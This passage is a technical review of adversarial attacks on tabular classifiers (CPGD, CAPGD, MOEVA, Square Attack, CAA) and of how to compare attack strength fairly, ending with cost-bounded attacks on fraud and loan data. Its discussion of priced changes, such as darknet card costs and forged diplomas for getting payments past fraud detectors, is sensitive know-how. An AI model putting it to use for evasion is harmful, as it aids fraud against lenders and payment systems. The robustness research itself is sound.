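Gradient-based attacks can easily handle immutable features and bounds by setting the gradients of immutable features to zero and clipping the others to their allowed ranges. Relations between features are harder to preserve. FGSM shifts the loan amount and the monthly instalment by ε each, in whatever directions raise the loss, so the two agree with the repayment formula only by coincidence. This is why plain PGD produced no valid loan applications in the experiment described earlier.

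A sign step also moves every feature by the same number of scaled units, so the change in dollars depends on the scaling. L2 steps depend on it even more. If z = (x − μ)/σ is the scaled feature, then ∂L/∂z = σ · ∂L/∂x, so a larger σ gives a larger gradient and a longer step in z. Converting the step back to dollars multiplies by σ again. Doubling σ for one feature therefore makes its dollar change four times as large relative to the others, even though the model's behaviour and the applicant are the same.

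### CPGD: a penalty for broken constraints

Simonetto and colleagues proposed constrained projected gradient descent (CPGD) in 2021. It replaces the loss with

L′(x) = L(x) − Σ penalty(x, ω),

where the sum runs over the feature constraints ω. Each penalty is zero if the row obeys the rule and grows with the size of the violation. The table shows the three basic forms in raw units. The rule on accounts comes from Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*.

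| Rule | Penalty | Example | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a ≤ b | max(0, a − b) | 12 open accounts, 10 accounts in total | 2 |
| a = b | Absolute difference | Instalment of $664.29 where the formula gives $581.02 | 83.27 |
| a belongs to a set | Distance to the nearest member | Term of 41 months where only 36 or 60 is possible | 5 |

If a row must obey two rules, the attack adds their penalties, and if obeying either rule is enough, it uses the smaller penalty. Because these penalties are differentiable almost everywhere, the attack can use their gradient to move back towards valid rows.

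However, L′ trades loss against validity at a fixed rate. A row with a loss of 2.0 and a penalty of 0.1 scores 1.9, which is higher than a valid row with a loss of 1.5, although the first row is useless to the attacker. Non-convex penalties are also difficult to handle, so the 2021 version leaves them out of the gradient and uses a repair function to correct the affected features after each step.

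On the LendingClub data, CPGD found rows within the constraints and the budget for 61.68 per cent of the applications and changed the prediction for 22.03 per cent, but did both for only 9.85 per cent. On the botnet data, it changed only 17.57 per cent of the predictions, far fewer than plain PGD, and still produced no valid rows.

### CAPGD step by step

In 2024 Simonetto and colleagues kept the penalised loss and changed how the attack moves. Their constrained adaptive PGD (CAPGD) works as follows:

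1. Start from the original row x₀. Take a first step of size η = 2ε along the slope of L′ and project the result back into the budget.
2. Compute the next gradient step, z = Π(x_k + η∇L′(x_k)).
3. Combine it with the previous movement: x_{k+1} = Π(x_k + 0.75(z − x_k) + 0.25(x_k − x_{k−1})).
4. Repair the row by recalculating every feature that an equation determines.
5. Store the row if its L′ is the highest so far.
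6. At certain checkpoints, halve η if progress has stalled. Return to step 2 until the iterations run out.
7. Repeat the procedure from a random point within the budget.

The first step is as long as the permitted region is wide, so the attack can cross the region in one step. CAPGD then halves the step size η at a checkpoint only if fewer than 75 per cent of the steps since the last checkpoint raised L′, or if η did not change at the last checkpoint and the best L′ has not improved since. The paper's experiments use ten iterations, which puts the checkpoints at iterations 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. All of the first three steps must raise L′ to avoid a cut at the first checkpoint, since two out of three is only 67 per cent.

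The combination in step 3 is called momentum, and it damps sudden reversals. Suppose a feature has just moved from 0.10 to 0.20 and the gradient step would take it back to 0.16. The new value is 0.20 − 0.75 × 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.195, so the feature hardly moves until another gradient step goes in the same direction.

Repair handles equations such as the repayment formula. If the attack lowers the $20,000 loan by $2,507, repair sets the instalment to $581.02. Only the penalty handles inequalities. Repair comes after projection, so it can push a row slightly over the budget. The 2021 formula for CPGD puts projection after repair, so projection can undo a repair.

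A gradient-based attack can start from the original row, which satisfies all constraints, or from a random point, which may lead it away from a region where every nearby optimum is invalid.

### CAPGD against CPGD and LowProFool

Simonetto and colleagues compared the three attacks on four datasets and five neural-network designs for tabular data. They used an L2 budget of 0.5, which is too small to allow any switch between unscaled one-hot columns. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent for five of the 20 combinations of dataset and network.

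| Data | Model | No attack | LowProFool | CPGD | CAPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing URLs | TabTransformer | 93.6 | 93.6 | 91.9 | 10.9 |
| LendingClub loans | RLN | 68.3 | 68.3 | 68.3 | 0.2 |
| LendingClub loans | STG | 66.4 | 66.4 | 66.4 | 55.5 |
| Intensive-care survival | TabNet | 79.7 | 79.7 | 76.0 | 10.2 |
| Botnet traffic | TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 96.1 |

Across all combinations, CAPGD found valid adversarial examples for 6,597 original rows on which both CPGD and LowProFool failed. CPGD succeeded on 132 rows and LowProFool on 3, and CAPGD also succeeded on all of those. The totals combine results from different models, so one row can count several times.

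Part of CPGD's poor result may come from its step sizes. According to the formula in the 2024 paper, the first step is ε/10, and with ten iterations each later step is a tenth the size of the one before. If each step moves the row by that distance, all ten use about 11 per cent of the budget. The default PGD of Rajhans and Khawarey has the same fault, but less severely. CPGD broke 9.85 per cent of the loan applications in 2021 but did not lower robust accuracy on any of the five loan models in 2024. The networks were different, so this comparison is only suggestive.

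The researchers also removed parts of CAPGD one at a time. On the phishing data with TabTransformer, removing the adaptive steps raised robust accuracy from 10.9 to 34.6 per cent, removing the random start raised it to 12.6, and removing repair did not change it. All of these figures are far below CPGD's 91.9. The researchers did not test the long first step or the momentum separately, so it is unclear which of them accounts for the rest of the gap. The comparison shows that CAPGD is far stronger than CPGD as configured, but it does not show that better handling of constraints is the reason.

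Repair did matter on the loan data, where removing it raised TabNet's robust accuracy from 6.3 to 30.4 per cent. Repair acts only on equations. The loan data has several, while the phishing rules are mostly inequalities and conditions, such as the rule that a hostname cannot be longer than the full address.

LowProFool's three successes are weak evidence of how well it does what it was designed to do. It minimises a weighted distance that the experiment did not measure, and it ignores relations that the experiment enforced.

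CAPGD did not lower the accuracy of any of the five models on the botnet data. Search-based attacks broke some of them under the same budget, so not all of the models were robust.

### Success and number of features changed

TabAttackBench (He et al.) compares five gradient-based attacks, FGSM, BIM, PGD, C&W and DeepFool, on 11 datasets, with random Gaussian noise as a baseline. The target models were logistic regression, an MLP, TabTransformer and FT-Transformer. The benchmark includes no greedy search, so it cannot rank greedy search against gradient-based attacks. It also does not check feature constraints.

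FGSM, BIM and PGD succeeded more often than C&W and DeepFool on most datasets at the same nominal ε. But the first three attacks use L∞ and the other two use L2, so equal values of ε are not equal budgets. On the Higgs data, with 28 features, an L∞ budget of 0.3 permits an L2 distance of up to 0.3 × √28, or about 1.59. The paper's success-rate formula, as written, also counts rows that the model already misclassified as successes, so an attack that changed nothing would score 36 per cent against logistic regression on Higgs.

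FGSM often did about as well as BIM and PGD. The experimental settings may explain some of this. The paper's set-up gives the iterative attacks ten steps of ε/10, with which BIM ends exactly where FGSM does unless a slope changes sign on the way. (Its later discussion of BIM's failures gives a default step of 0.2 instead.)

The attacks differ more clearly in how many features they change. On purely numerical data the shares were:

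| Attack | Share of features changed |
|---|---|
| FGSM, BIM, PGD | About 80 to 100 per cent |
| C&W | Mostly 50 to 74 per cent; 5 to 28 per cent on MiniBooNE |
| DeepFool | Mostly 17 to 80 per cent |

C&W changed between about 3 and 14 of MiniBooNE's 50 features. A low count is not always a sign of precision, because C&W changed no features against logistic regression on two datasets.

On data with many categories, most of the attacks barely changed the categorical columns. The Adult census dataset has 6 numerical features and 8 categorical ones, which one-hot encoding turns into 99 columns. Against the neural networks, FGSM, BIM, C&W and DeepFool changed at most about 1 per cent of these columns, while PGD changed about half. He and colleagues suggest that PGD's projection helps it navigate the discrete columns.

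PGD's random start is a simpler explanation. Most one-hot columns hold a 0. Random noise raises about half of them and pushes the rest below zero, and clipping to the data's range then sets those back to 0. This would change about half the columns even if no gradient reached them, and FGSM changed almost no columns, which suggests that hardly any gradient did. Whatever the cause, these rows cannot be valid, because switching all eight categorical features changes only 16 of the 99 columns and PGD changed about 50.

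## Evolutionary search, random search and combined attacks

Against one network trained on the LendingClub data, the graph search BF* lowered robust accuracy from 69.5 to 61.1 per cent, and the gradient-based attack CAPGD lowered it to 27.1. Simonetto and colleagues also ran MOEVA, an evolutionary attack, under the same budget, and it lowered robust accuracy to 10.7 per cent. An evaluator who ran only BF* and CAPGD would have reported 27.1 per cent, which is too high. Comparing two attacks shows which is stronger, but both results can still be far from the model's true robust accuracy, so it is useful to check them with attacks that work on a different principle.

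### One generation of MOEVA

Simonetto and colleagues introduced MOEVA in 2021 alongside CPGD. MOEVA is a genetic algorithm that keeps a population of altered versions of a row, creates new ones by mixing and randomly changing them, and discards the worst. It needs the model's scores and the feature constraints but no gradients, so it also works on random forests.

The population starts as identical copies of the original row. In preliminary experiments this worked better than random starting rows, which the researchers put down to the original satisfying every constraint. Each generation has five steps:

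1. Choose pairs of parents. The paper's main text describes a tournament in which the better of two rows becomes a parent, but its appendix draws parents at random.
2. Create children by crossover, which cuts both parents at the same two places in the column order and swaps the sections between the cuts.
3. Mutate the children by randomly changing some of their features.
4. Score every child on the three objectives.
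5. Add the children to the population and select the rows that survive.

In the first generation all parents are identical, so crossover has no effect and mutation creates the first differences. Mutation draws new values from a distribution that favours small changes. With a common setting (an index of 20), half of all mutations to a loan amount between $500 and $40,000 change it by less than about $1,300. Mutation never changes an immutable feature or moves a value outside its bounds.

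The researchers say that crossover helps preserve constraints because children keep their parents' values. This is true of rules about single features, but not of rules that relate features to each other. If a child takes a loan amount of $17,493 from one parent and an instalment of $664.29 from the other, it breaks the repayment formula. The risk depends on the order of the columns. In a table with 40 columns, two random cuts separate neighbouring columns about 5 per cent of the time and columns 20 places apart about 51 per cent of the time.

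Random mutation would also almost never produce the exact instalment that the formula requires. In the 2023 version of their work, Simonetto and colleagues use the same repair step as in CAPGD for all their attacks, including MOEVA.

### Three objectives and selection

MOEVA minimises three quantities:

- g₁(x) = h(x), the model's score for the class the attacker wants to escape, such as "default"
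- g₂(x) = ‖x − x₀‖, the distance from the original row
- g₃(x) = Σ penalty(x, ω), the total constraint violation, with the same penalties as CPGD.

An altered row succeeds if g₁ is below the classification threshold, g₂ is at most ε, and g₃ is zero. The table shows five invented rows, with the threshold and ε both set to 0.5.

| Row | Score | Distance | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
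| P | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Q | 0.45 | 0.40 | 2 |
| R | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0 |
| S | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0 |

One row dominates another if it is at least as good on all three objectives and better on at least one. P dominates R because it has a lower score and a shorter distance. No row dominates any of the other four, so these form the first front. MOEVA then sets them aside and finds the next front among the remaining rows. It fills the new population front by front. If the last front only partly fits, MOEVA picks rows from it that represent different trade-offs between the objectives.

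None of the five rows is a successful attack yet, but Q and S are close. Suppose Q has 12 open accounts but only 10 accounts in total. A mutation that lowers the number of open accounts to 10 makes the row valid, and the attack succeeds if the model still misclassifies it. BF* could never pass through Q because it visits only valid rows. CPGD could, but its fixed trade-off between loss and penalty depends on the penalty's units. Changing the units of MOEVA's total penalty does not change which rows dominate which.

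### What MOEVA costs

MOEVA queries the model once for each child, so the number of queries in a run is about the number of generations times the children per generation. In 2024 the researchers used 100 generations, 100 children per generation and a population of 200. This comes to 10,000 queries per row, compared with 1,900 for the forward stepwise search described earlier and about 20 forward and backward passes for CAPGD.

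The published algorithm always runs for the full number of generations, although many rows need far fewer. On the 2021 loan network, MOEVA had a success rate of 84 per cent after 12 generations and 97.48 per cent after 100. If the search stopped at each row's first success, it would need no more than about 26 generations per row on average, but it would lose the chance to find a smaller change in later generations.

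An evaluator using MOEVA has to choose the number of generations, the population size, the number of children and the mutation rate. The 2021 paper presents the attack as needing no tuning for a new domain, while the 2024 paper lists the attack's many settings as a weakness. The 2021 results support the 2024 paper's view. On the botnet data, MOEVA's success rate was 12.92 per cent after 100 generations, 99.48 per cent after 500 and 100 per cent after 1,000, so an evaluator who stopped at 100 would have wrongly concluded that the model was robust.

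### Square Attack

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, developed a simpler search for images. It keeps a single altered input and proposes random changes to it. Unlike random sampling, which draws each candidate independently, it builds on every change that helps. For an L∞ budget it works as follows:

```
shift every pixel to its upper or lower limit, in random stripes
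repeat until the prediction flips or the queries run out:
    choose a random square of pixels
    in each colour channel, move the whole square
        to the upper limit or to the lower limit
    if the loss rises, keep the change; otherwise undo it
```

The limits are ε above and below the original value. The paper defines its loss as the correct class's score minus the highest other score and minimises it, which amounts to the same thing. Each proposal takes one query. The squares start large and shrink on a fixed schedule, much as a gradient-based attack reduces its step size.

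An L2 budget limits the combined size of all pixel changes, so the attack resets one square to its original values and uses the freed budget on another. In the loan example, if the perturbation is (−0.3, +0.4) and the budget is 0.5, undoing the change to the loan amount lets the change in income grow to +0.5.

### Squares in a row of features

A row has no second dimension, so a "square" becomes a block of features that the attack changes together. The evaluator can choose neighbouring columns or draw the features at random. On images, the shape matters a great deal. Against one ImageNet classifier, the attack needed 73 queries on average with squares and 339 with the same number of randomly scattered pixels. Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute this to the filters of convolutional networks, which process small patches of an image. A square completely covers more of these patches than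 any other shape of the same area.

A plain neural network or a tree ensemble for tabular data has no such filters, and the order of its input columns is usually arbitrary. Changing neighbouring columns together therefore has no advantage unless related features happen to be adjacent. There is also little reason to move them all in the same direction, since raising income and raising debt may have opposite effects. Without adjacent blocks and a shared direction, Square Attack is an ordinary random search over groups of features.

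Rajhans and Khawarey gave Square Attack 150 queries per row and an initial block of half the features (24 of the 48 in their phishing data). The original schedule, designed for 10,000 queries, halves the block at queries 10, 50, 200 and 1,000 and four more times after that. Scaled down to 150 queries, it would reduce the block to one or two features after the first 15 queries. For most of the run, Square Attack would resemble a one-feature search with random proposals, except that every feature starts at one of its limits.

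Square Attack has no mechanism for enforcing feature constraints, and Rajhans and Khawarey did not enforce any. The attack starts by changing every feature, which gives one-hot columns fractional values and breaks nearly every equation relating features.

They also did not run Square Attack on their neural network, because they considered white-box attacks strictly stronger when gradients are available. The image results contradict this. On a handwritten-digit classifier trained to resist L∞ attacks, PGD with 100 restarts reduced robust accuracy to 59.8 per cent under an L2 budget of 2, while a single run of Square Attack reduced it to 16.7 per cent. A score-based search is therefore worth running on neural networks too.

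Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that a variant with independent random signs approaches a point where the gradient of the loss is zero. The proof assumes no perturbation budget and a smooth loss, which tree ensembles do not have. A point with zero gradient also need not be an adversarial example.

### Several changes at once

In the earlier loan example, forward stepwise search started with A, the best single change, and missed B and C, which flip the prediction only when made together. MOEVA can find the pair if mutation makes both changes to the same child, or if crossover combines a parent that has B with a parent that has C. Crossover can do this only if both parents survive long enough to be combined. If all three changes are equally large, the row with A dominates the rows with only B or only C, so those rows survive only if the population has room for later fronts.

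Square Attack can find pairs of numeric changes without making one change first. If an attack needs two particular features at particular limits, one random start in four has both. The chance falls to about one in a thousand for ten features. After the start, a block can also move both features at once, which helps when neither change is useful alone.

The disadvantage of random search is that many queries achieve nothing. With 40 features and ten values for each, the first round of forward stepwise search tests all 400 single changes, so it always finds the best one. A search that draws 400 single changes at random, with repeats, misses the best one 37 per cent of the time. Larger blocks mix useful changes with harmful ones. If one change in a block lowers the rejection score by 0.05 and two others raise it by 0.03 each, random search undoes all three, including the useful one.

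Results from random methods also vary between runs. For one botnet model, the 2024 paper reports a robust accuracy of 40.8 ± 4.7 per cent under MOEVA, so a single run can be misleading.

### CAA: the fast attack first

Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) combines CAPGD and MOEVA. It first sets aside the rows that the model already misclassifies and runs CAPGD on the rest. It then runs MOEVA on the rows where CAPGD found no valid adversarial example within the budget. Rows where both attacks fail count as robust.

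This saves time because MOEVA is slow and often has few rows left to attack. Let c₁ be the time CAPGD needs for all rows, c₂ the time MOEVA needs for all rows, and s the share of rows that CAPGD breaks. If running time is proportional to the number of rows, CAA takes

c₁ + (1 − s) · c₂.

This is less than c₂ whenever s is larger than c₁/c₂. For TabTransformer on the phishing data, CAPGD took about 1 second and MOEVA 75, so running CAPGD first would save time if it broke more than about one row in 75, and it broke 88 per cent. By the formula, CAA should take about 10 seconds. It took 17, probably because part of MOEVA's running time does not shrink with the number of rows. On the botnet data, CAPGD broke no rows, and CAA was slower than MOEVA alone (110 seconds against 98 for TabTransformer).

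The order of the attacks affects how much computation is needed but, apart from random variation, doesn't change which rows the combination breaks. A row counts as broken if either attack succeeds, so CAA should be at least as strong as the better of the two. On the phishing model, robust accuracy was 10.9 per cent under CAPGD, 18.2 under MOEVA and 8.9 under CAA. AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks for images, relies on the same principle and includes Square Attack.

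The 2023 version of CAA ran CPGD before CAPGD. The 2024 version dropped CPGD, which the new CAPGD had made redundant. The researchers also considered adding BF*, but it broke only five rows that neither CAPGD nor MOEVA could break, and it took much longer to run.

CAA passes nothing from CAPGD to MOEVA, which starts from copies of the original row even if CAPGD came close to flipping the prediction. CAA also needs a differentiable model for its first stage. On a tree ensemble, an evaluator has to run MOEVA alone or get gradients from a surrogate, a differentiable model trained to imitate the target.

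## Measuring attack strength under a fixed budget

When CAPGD fails, CAA continues the search with MOEVA. Its lead over CAPGD therefore shows the benefit of extra search, but doesn't establish that MOEVA is the better method. To compare the strength of two attacks, an evaluator has to give both the same limits on how far they can change an input and how much they can search.

A movement budget limits how far the altered row may be from the original, measured by a norm, the number of changed features or a cost. A search budget limits how many queries, gradient passes, iterations or seconds an attack may use to find that row. True robust accuracy depends on the movement budget because a larger one permits more altered rows. The search budget affects only the measured figure, which more search brings closer to the true one, provided that the attack keeps every success it finds.

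Papers often use "the budget" to mean either the limit on changes or the limit on computation, and many algorithms tie the two together. Forward stepwise search makes one change per round, so a higher limit on changes also allows more queries. In the earlier example with 40 features, five changes took 1,900 queries, and ten would take 3,550. In PGD, cutting the number of steps to save time can also keep the attack from moving the input as far as its limit allows. Bao and colleagues use "attack budget" to mean the largest number of features an attack may change, and they set a separate time limit of 1,000 seconds.

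### Queries, passes and seconds

A tight query limit favours gradient-based attacks because the backward pass in each PGD step does not count as a query, although it supplies most of the information. Without the backward pass, an attacker would need 41 queries to estimate the slopes for 40 features, one for the current row and one for a small change to each feature.

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis et al., 2026), a study of attacks on image classifiers, counts forward and backward passes equally. By that measure, ten PGD steps use 20 passes. With 20 passes, forward stepwise search could test only 20 of the 400 single changes in its first round. With 1,900 passes, it could finish all five rounds, and PGD could make 95 ten-step runs from different random starts. The choice of limit can therefore determine which attack does better.

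Query counts can also mislead when an attack mixes queries with gradients. Bao and colleagues compared forward stepwise search with a version that uses gradients to shortlist features. On restaurant and shop reviews, with each word treated as a categorical feature, the gradient-guided version needed 7,000 queries instead of 24,000 but took 1.25 seconds instead of 0.52. On health records, it used about 1,660 times fewer queries (35 against 58,000) but ran only about 18 times faster (27.5 seconds against 482).

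Running time in seconds includes all the work, but it depends on the hardware and the code. Greedy search can send all 400 candidates of a round to the model in one batch, while PGD has to finish each step before it starts the next. Researchers should therefore report both passes and seconds, but few do. Of the 53 studies Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed, 18 addressed efficiency and 24 did not mention it. Most of the 18 gave an average running time, and Dyrmishi and colleagues name only two that also gave the number of queries.

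### Equal movement, unequal search

Greedy search suits a limit on the number of changed features (L0) because it concentrates its changes on few features. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) explains that a limit on L2 or L∞ lets an attack alter many features, while a limit on L0 lets it change a few features by any amount. The paper's attack uses a cost that combines the number of changed features with the largest standardised change.

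However, gradient-based attacks can work under an L0 limit. *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack and Adversarial Training* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2022) introduces PCAA, which gives each categorical feature a probability for every category and uses gradients to adjust these probabilities. A penalty discourages distributions that would change too many features. PCAA then draws complete rows from the probabilities and succeeds if the model misclassifies a row that stays within the limit.

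The table shows four comparisons in which both attacks had the same limit on changed features. Bao and colleagues used a thorough greedy search that re-tests subsets of earlier changes. Xu and colleagues used one that takes less computation, ranking the features once and then searching among the top few.

| Study | Data | Changes allowed | More successful attack | Less successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
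| Bao and colleagues | Network incidents | 5 | Greedy, 80% in 136 s | Gradient, 59% in 21 s |
| Bao and colleagues | Health records | 6 | Gradient, 94% in 2.3 s | Greedy, 84% in 482 s |
| Xu and colleagues | Network incidents | 5 | Gradient, 96.6% in 14.6 s | Greedy, 91.2% in 43.2 s |
| Xu and colleagues | Gene sequences | 5 | Gradient, 92.9% in 3.0 s | Greedy, 83.7% in 0.9 s |

None of these comparisons matched the amount of search each attack did. A shared time limit doesn't either, because it restricts only the slower attack. But an unmatched comparison can still show which attack is stronger if the more successful one also used less time. PCAA won on the network incidents in a third of the time, and cutting the greedy search to PCAA's 14.6 seconds could only have lowered its success rate. The gradient-based attack's win on the health records is conclusive for the same reason. The other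 two results are inconclusive because the winner took longer, and the loser might have caught up with the same time.

The results for gene sequences suggest that it would have. Xu and colleagues also tested an exhaustive search that ranks the features in the same way as the greedy one but then tries every combination of values for the top few. With four changes allowed, the results were:

| Attack | Success rate | Seconds |
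|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 80.6% | 0.92 |
| Exhaustive among the top features | 90.1% | 2.73 |
| PCAA | 90.3% | 2.56 |

PCAA beats greedy search by almost ten points, but an exhaustive search without gradients matched PCAA in about the same time. The data has 60 features with five categories each, so ranking the features takes about 300 queries. Searching the top four features then takes about 20 more queries with greedy search, or 5⁴ = 625 with exhaustive search. The exhaustive search is practical only because there are few categories. On the network data, where each feature has 1,103 possible values, it ran for over ten hours when three changes were allowed.

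Figures from different papers are even harder to compare. On the same network data, with the same limit of five changes, Bao and colleagues' thorough greedy search scored 80 per cent, and Xu and colleagues' less computationally intensive one scored 91 per cent. Each team trained its own classifiers, and that alone could explain the gap.

### One budget or a whole curve

A bounded (fixed-budget) attack reports only whether it flipped each row within ε, while an unbounded (minimum-change) attack also gives d(x), the size of the smallest successful change it found for row x. A single run of a minimum-change attack gives robust accuracy at every budget:

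ρ(ε) = share of rows with d(x) > ε,

where d(x) is zero for rows that the model already gets wrong. Each d(x) is at least as large as the true minimum, so the whole curve is an upper bound. A fixed-budget attack needs a separate run for each point on the curve.

On tables, the curve can jump where a new kind of change becomes affordable. For a switch of category in unscaled one-hot columns, that is at an L2 budget of 1.41. Suppose a gradient-based attack is good at small numeric changes and a greedy search is good at switching categories. Their success rates might be:

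| L2 budget | Gradient-based | Greedy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% | 20% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 25% |
| 1.5 | 55% | 70% |

Testing only at a budget of 0.5 would make the gradient-based attack look twice as strong as greedy search, while testing only at 1.5 would put greedy search first. An average over budgets, such as the Robustness Index, does not solve the problem. The gradient-based attack has the better average over these three budgets (48 per cent against 38), but that average does not show which attack is stronger when the attacker can switch a category.

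Scionis and colleagues found such reversals on images. They ranked 20 defended classifiers with AutoAttack at different L2 budgets, and 17 of them moved by at least five places. The ranking of attacks also depended on whether they were compared at a single budget or over a whole curve. Under L∞, the combination of minimum-change attacks did at least as well as AutoAttack on 10 of 13 classifiers over whole curves, but on only 5 of 13 at AutoAttack's standard budget. The differences at that budget were small, averaging about 0.2 percentage points.

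To score an attack over the whole curve, they use an index from *AttackBench* (2024), a benchmark of gradient-based attacks on images. It compares the attack with the best result that any attack in the pool achieved on each row:

index = (A₀ − A) / (A₀ − A*).

A is the area under the robust-accuracy curve for the attack, A* is the area if the evaluator takes the smallest d(x) from the pool for each row, and A₀ is the area if accuracy never fell. If these are 0.50, 0.40 and 0.90, the index is (0.90 − 0.50)/(0.90 − 0.40) = 0.8. An index of 1 means that no other attack in the pool found a smaller change for any row that affects the curve. The attack may still have missed the true minimum, because the whole pool may be weak.

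An evaluator can plot the same kind of curve for search effort by fixing ε and plotting success against passes. *GRAPE* (2026), which proposes a query-saving search method and does not study tables, reports such curves along with the number of queries to the first success. That number is misleading on its own if it averages only over the rows an attack broke. Suppose one attack breaks 20 easy rows with 50 queries each, and a stronger attack breaks the same rows equally fast and then 30 harder ones with 1,000 queries each. The stronger attack averages 620 queries per broken row, so it looks about twelve times less efficient.

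### A reversal on 100 rows

Counting only valid adversarial examples can reverse the ranking of two attacks, even when they have the same budget. Suppose an evaluator runs both attacks on 100 loan applications that the model classifies correctly. The gradient-based attack flips the model's prediction on 70, but only 30 of the altered rows satisfy the feature constraints. Greedy search flips 45, all of them valid, so it ranks higher once invalid rows are excluded.

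The totals do not show whether the attacks break the same rows. If 20 of the valid successes are shared, the results are:

| | Greedy succeeds | Greedy fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient succeeds | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Gradient fails | 25 | 45 | 70 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

Of the 100 rows, the gradient-based attack breaks 30 and greedy search breaks 45, with 20 broken by both. Together they break 30 + 45 − 20 = 55 rows, so robust accuracy on these rows is at most 45 per cent. Greedy search alone would have given a bound of 55 per cent. The gradient-based attack is weaker but still worth running, because it breaks ten rows that greedy search misses. The bound would have stayed at 55 per cent if greedy search had broken all 30 of the gradient-based attack's rows, and fallen to 25 per cent if the two attacks had shared none.

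Testing both attacks on the same rows makes the comparison more precise. Taken separately, their success rates have overlapping 95 per cent intervals of about 21 to 39 and 35 to 55 per cent. In a row-by-row comparison, only the 35 rows that exactly one attack broke can show a difference. The attack with the higher success rate broke 25 of these, and the other broke 10. If each attack were equally likely to break such a row, a split at least this uneven would occur in about 1.7 per cent of experiments. The lead is probably real, but its size is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval of about 4 to 26 percentage points.

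### Conditions for a fair comparison

Both attacks should start from the same correctly classified rows, and the evaluator should check the final rows with the same code, using the same constraints, norm, rounding and tolerance for equations. If the tolerances differ, one attack may fail because an instalment is off by a cent. Ben-Tov and colleagues report a "feasible success rate", which counts a row only if the model misclassifies it and the row satisfies the constraints.

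The attacks must also be compared using the same rule for counting success. When an attack may change only one feature, testing every possible change gives the highest success rate any attack can reach. The network data has 20 features with 1,103 values each, so this takes about 22,000 queries, which is roughly what Xu and colleagues' formula gives for their greedy search. Yet PCAA scored 67.6 per cent with one change and greedy search scored 66.1, so the greedy search must have missed some flips. It may have missed them because it kept the change with the highest loss, which does not always cause a misclassification. With three classes, probabilities of 0.34 for the correct class and 0.33 for each of the others give a higher loss than 0.40 for the correct class and 0.60 and 0 for the others, but only the second set is a misclassification.

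Evaluators should tune both attacks with equal care, on rows they do not use for the comparison. *AttackBench* warns that researchers tend to show new attacks beating earlier ones under different settings and numbers of passes, which can bias the result. Tuning can also use search effort that evaluators overlook. PCAA tries several penalty thresholds on each row and draws 100 samples for each, so a competing attack should get a similar number of attempts.

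Simple controls show how much an attack's search contributes. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) includes an "identity attack", which leaves every row unchanged. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) adds random noise under the same L∞ budget as the optimised attack. If noise flips the predictions for 8 rows in 100 and the attack flips 10, the search has added little. Both papers study models that learn from labelled example rows supplied with the row to classify. The 2026 paper also runs unchanged rows through the model twice to check that the predictions match.

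Random attacks need to be run with several seeds. The 2026 paper uses five and reports means and standard deviations. But repeating an attack on the same rows measures only the randomness of the attack. Xu and colleagues' intervals are at most ±0.12 percentage points, whereas a success rate of 50 per cent on 1,000 rows is uncertain by about ±3 points because a different sample of rows would give a different result. Forward stepwise search on a fixed model gives the same result every time, so its interval can come only from the choice of rows.

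As of October 2026, no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared greedy and gradient-based attacks on tabular data under matched query or time budgets. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* compares CAPGD with CAA, which searches more by design. Scionis and colleagues match the number of passes, but only among gradient-based attacks on images, and they note that including black-box attacks would require a more general unit for the budget. Existing results on tabular data therefore show which attack is stronger only where the more successful one also did less work.

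## Comparisons with priced or categorical changes

Fraudsters have to pay for many of the changes they make, and an L2 norm does not measure that cost. Kireev and colleagues (2023) therefore set limits in dollars when they compared Universal Greedy, their price-aware greedy search, with a version of PGD. Universal Greedy performed better, but the design of the PGD baseline may explain much of the gap.

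### Limits on cost and limits on profit

In a cost-bounded attack, the attacker looks for an altered row x′ that the classifier F gets wrong and that costs no more than a budget ε:

F(x′) ≠ y and c(x, x′) ≤ ε.

The total cost c is the sum of the prices of the individual feature changes. Any type of feature can have a price, and raising a value can cost more than lowering it.

A utility-bounded attack also considers what a success is worth. If g(x) is the attacker's gain, the profit (or utility) is g(x) − c(x, x′), and the attacker wants it to be at least τ. As long as the changes don't affect the gain, this gives each row its own cost budget:

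c(x, x′) ≤ g(x) − τ.

A card fraudster gains the amount of the payment. The table shows the most a fraudster would spend to disguise each of three payments.

| Payment | Cost budget of $10 | Break-even (τ = 0) | Profit of at least $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | $10 | $15 | No attack |
| $200 | $10 | $200 | $150 |
| $2,000 | $10 | $2,000 | $1,950 |

A different type of card costs $20 in this scenario. A fraudster who only needs to break even would buy one for the $200 payment but not for the $15 payment. A fraudster with a cost budget of $10 could not buy one, even to get a $2,000 payment past the detector.

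The choice of limit can change which model looks more robust. A detector that misses ten payments of $20 fails more often than one that misses a single payment of $2,000, but the losses are a tenth as large. Kireev and colleagues found a similar conflict on home-loan data. After they trained a network to resist attackers with a cost budget of $4,000, some utility-bounded attackers made more profit on average than they had against the undefended network.

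### Three datasets and their prices

The researchers attacked logistic regression, gradient-boosted trees and TabNet on three datasets.

| Data | Rows | What the attacker can change | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter accounts | More than 3,400 | Activity and account features | Number of followers |
| Card payments | About 600,000 | Device, email domain, card type | Amount of the payment |
| Home loans | About 300,000 | 28 of 33 features | Amount of credit |

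The prices are estimates for hypothetical scenarios, some of them based on darknet markets. The Twitter scenario subtracts the number of dollars from the number of followers, which in effect values each follower at $1.

The home-loan prices cover a range that no single norm would reproduce. Applying at a different hour costs 10 cents, a SIM card $10 and a forged diploma $1,000. To improve a credit score, an applicant pays $10,000 to share the account of someone with a perfect score of 1, and the researchers assume that this moves the applicant's score halfway to 1. Raising a score from x to x′ then costs

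$10,000 × log₂((1 − x) / (1 − x′)).

Going from 0.50 to 0.75 costs $10,000, and so does going from 0.90 to 0.95, although the first change is five times as large.

### Universal Greedy against PGD

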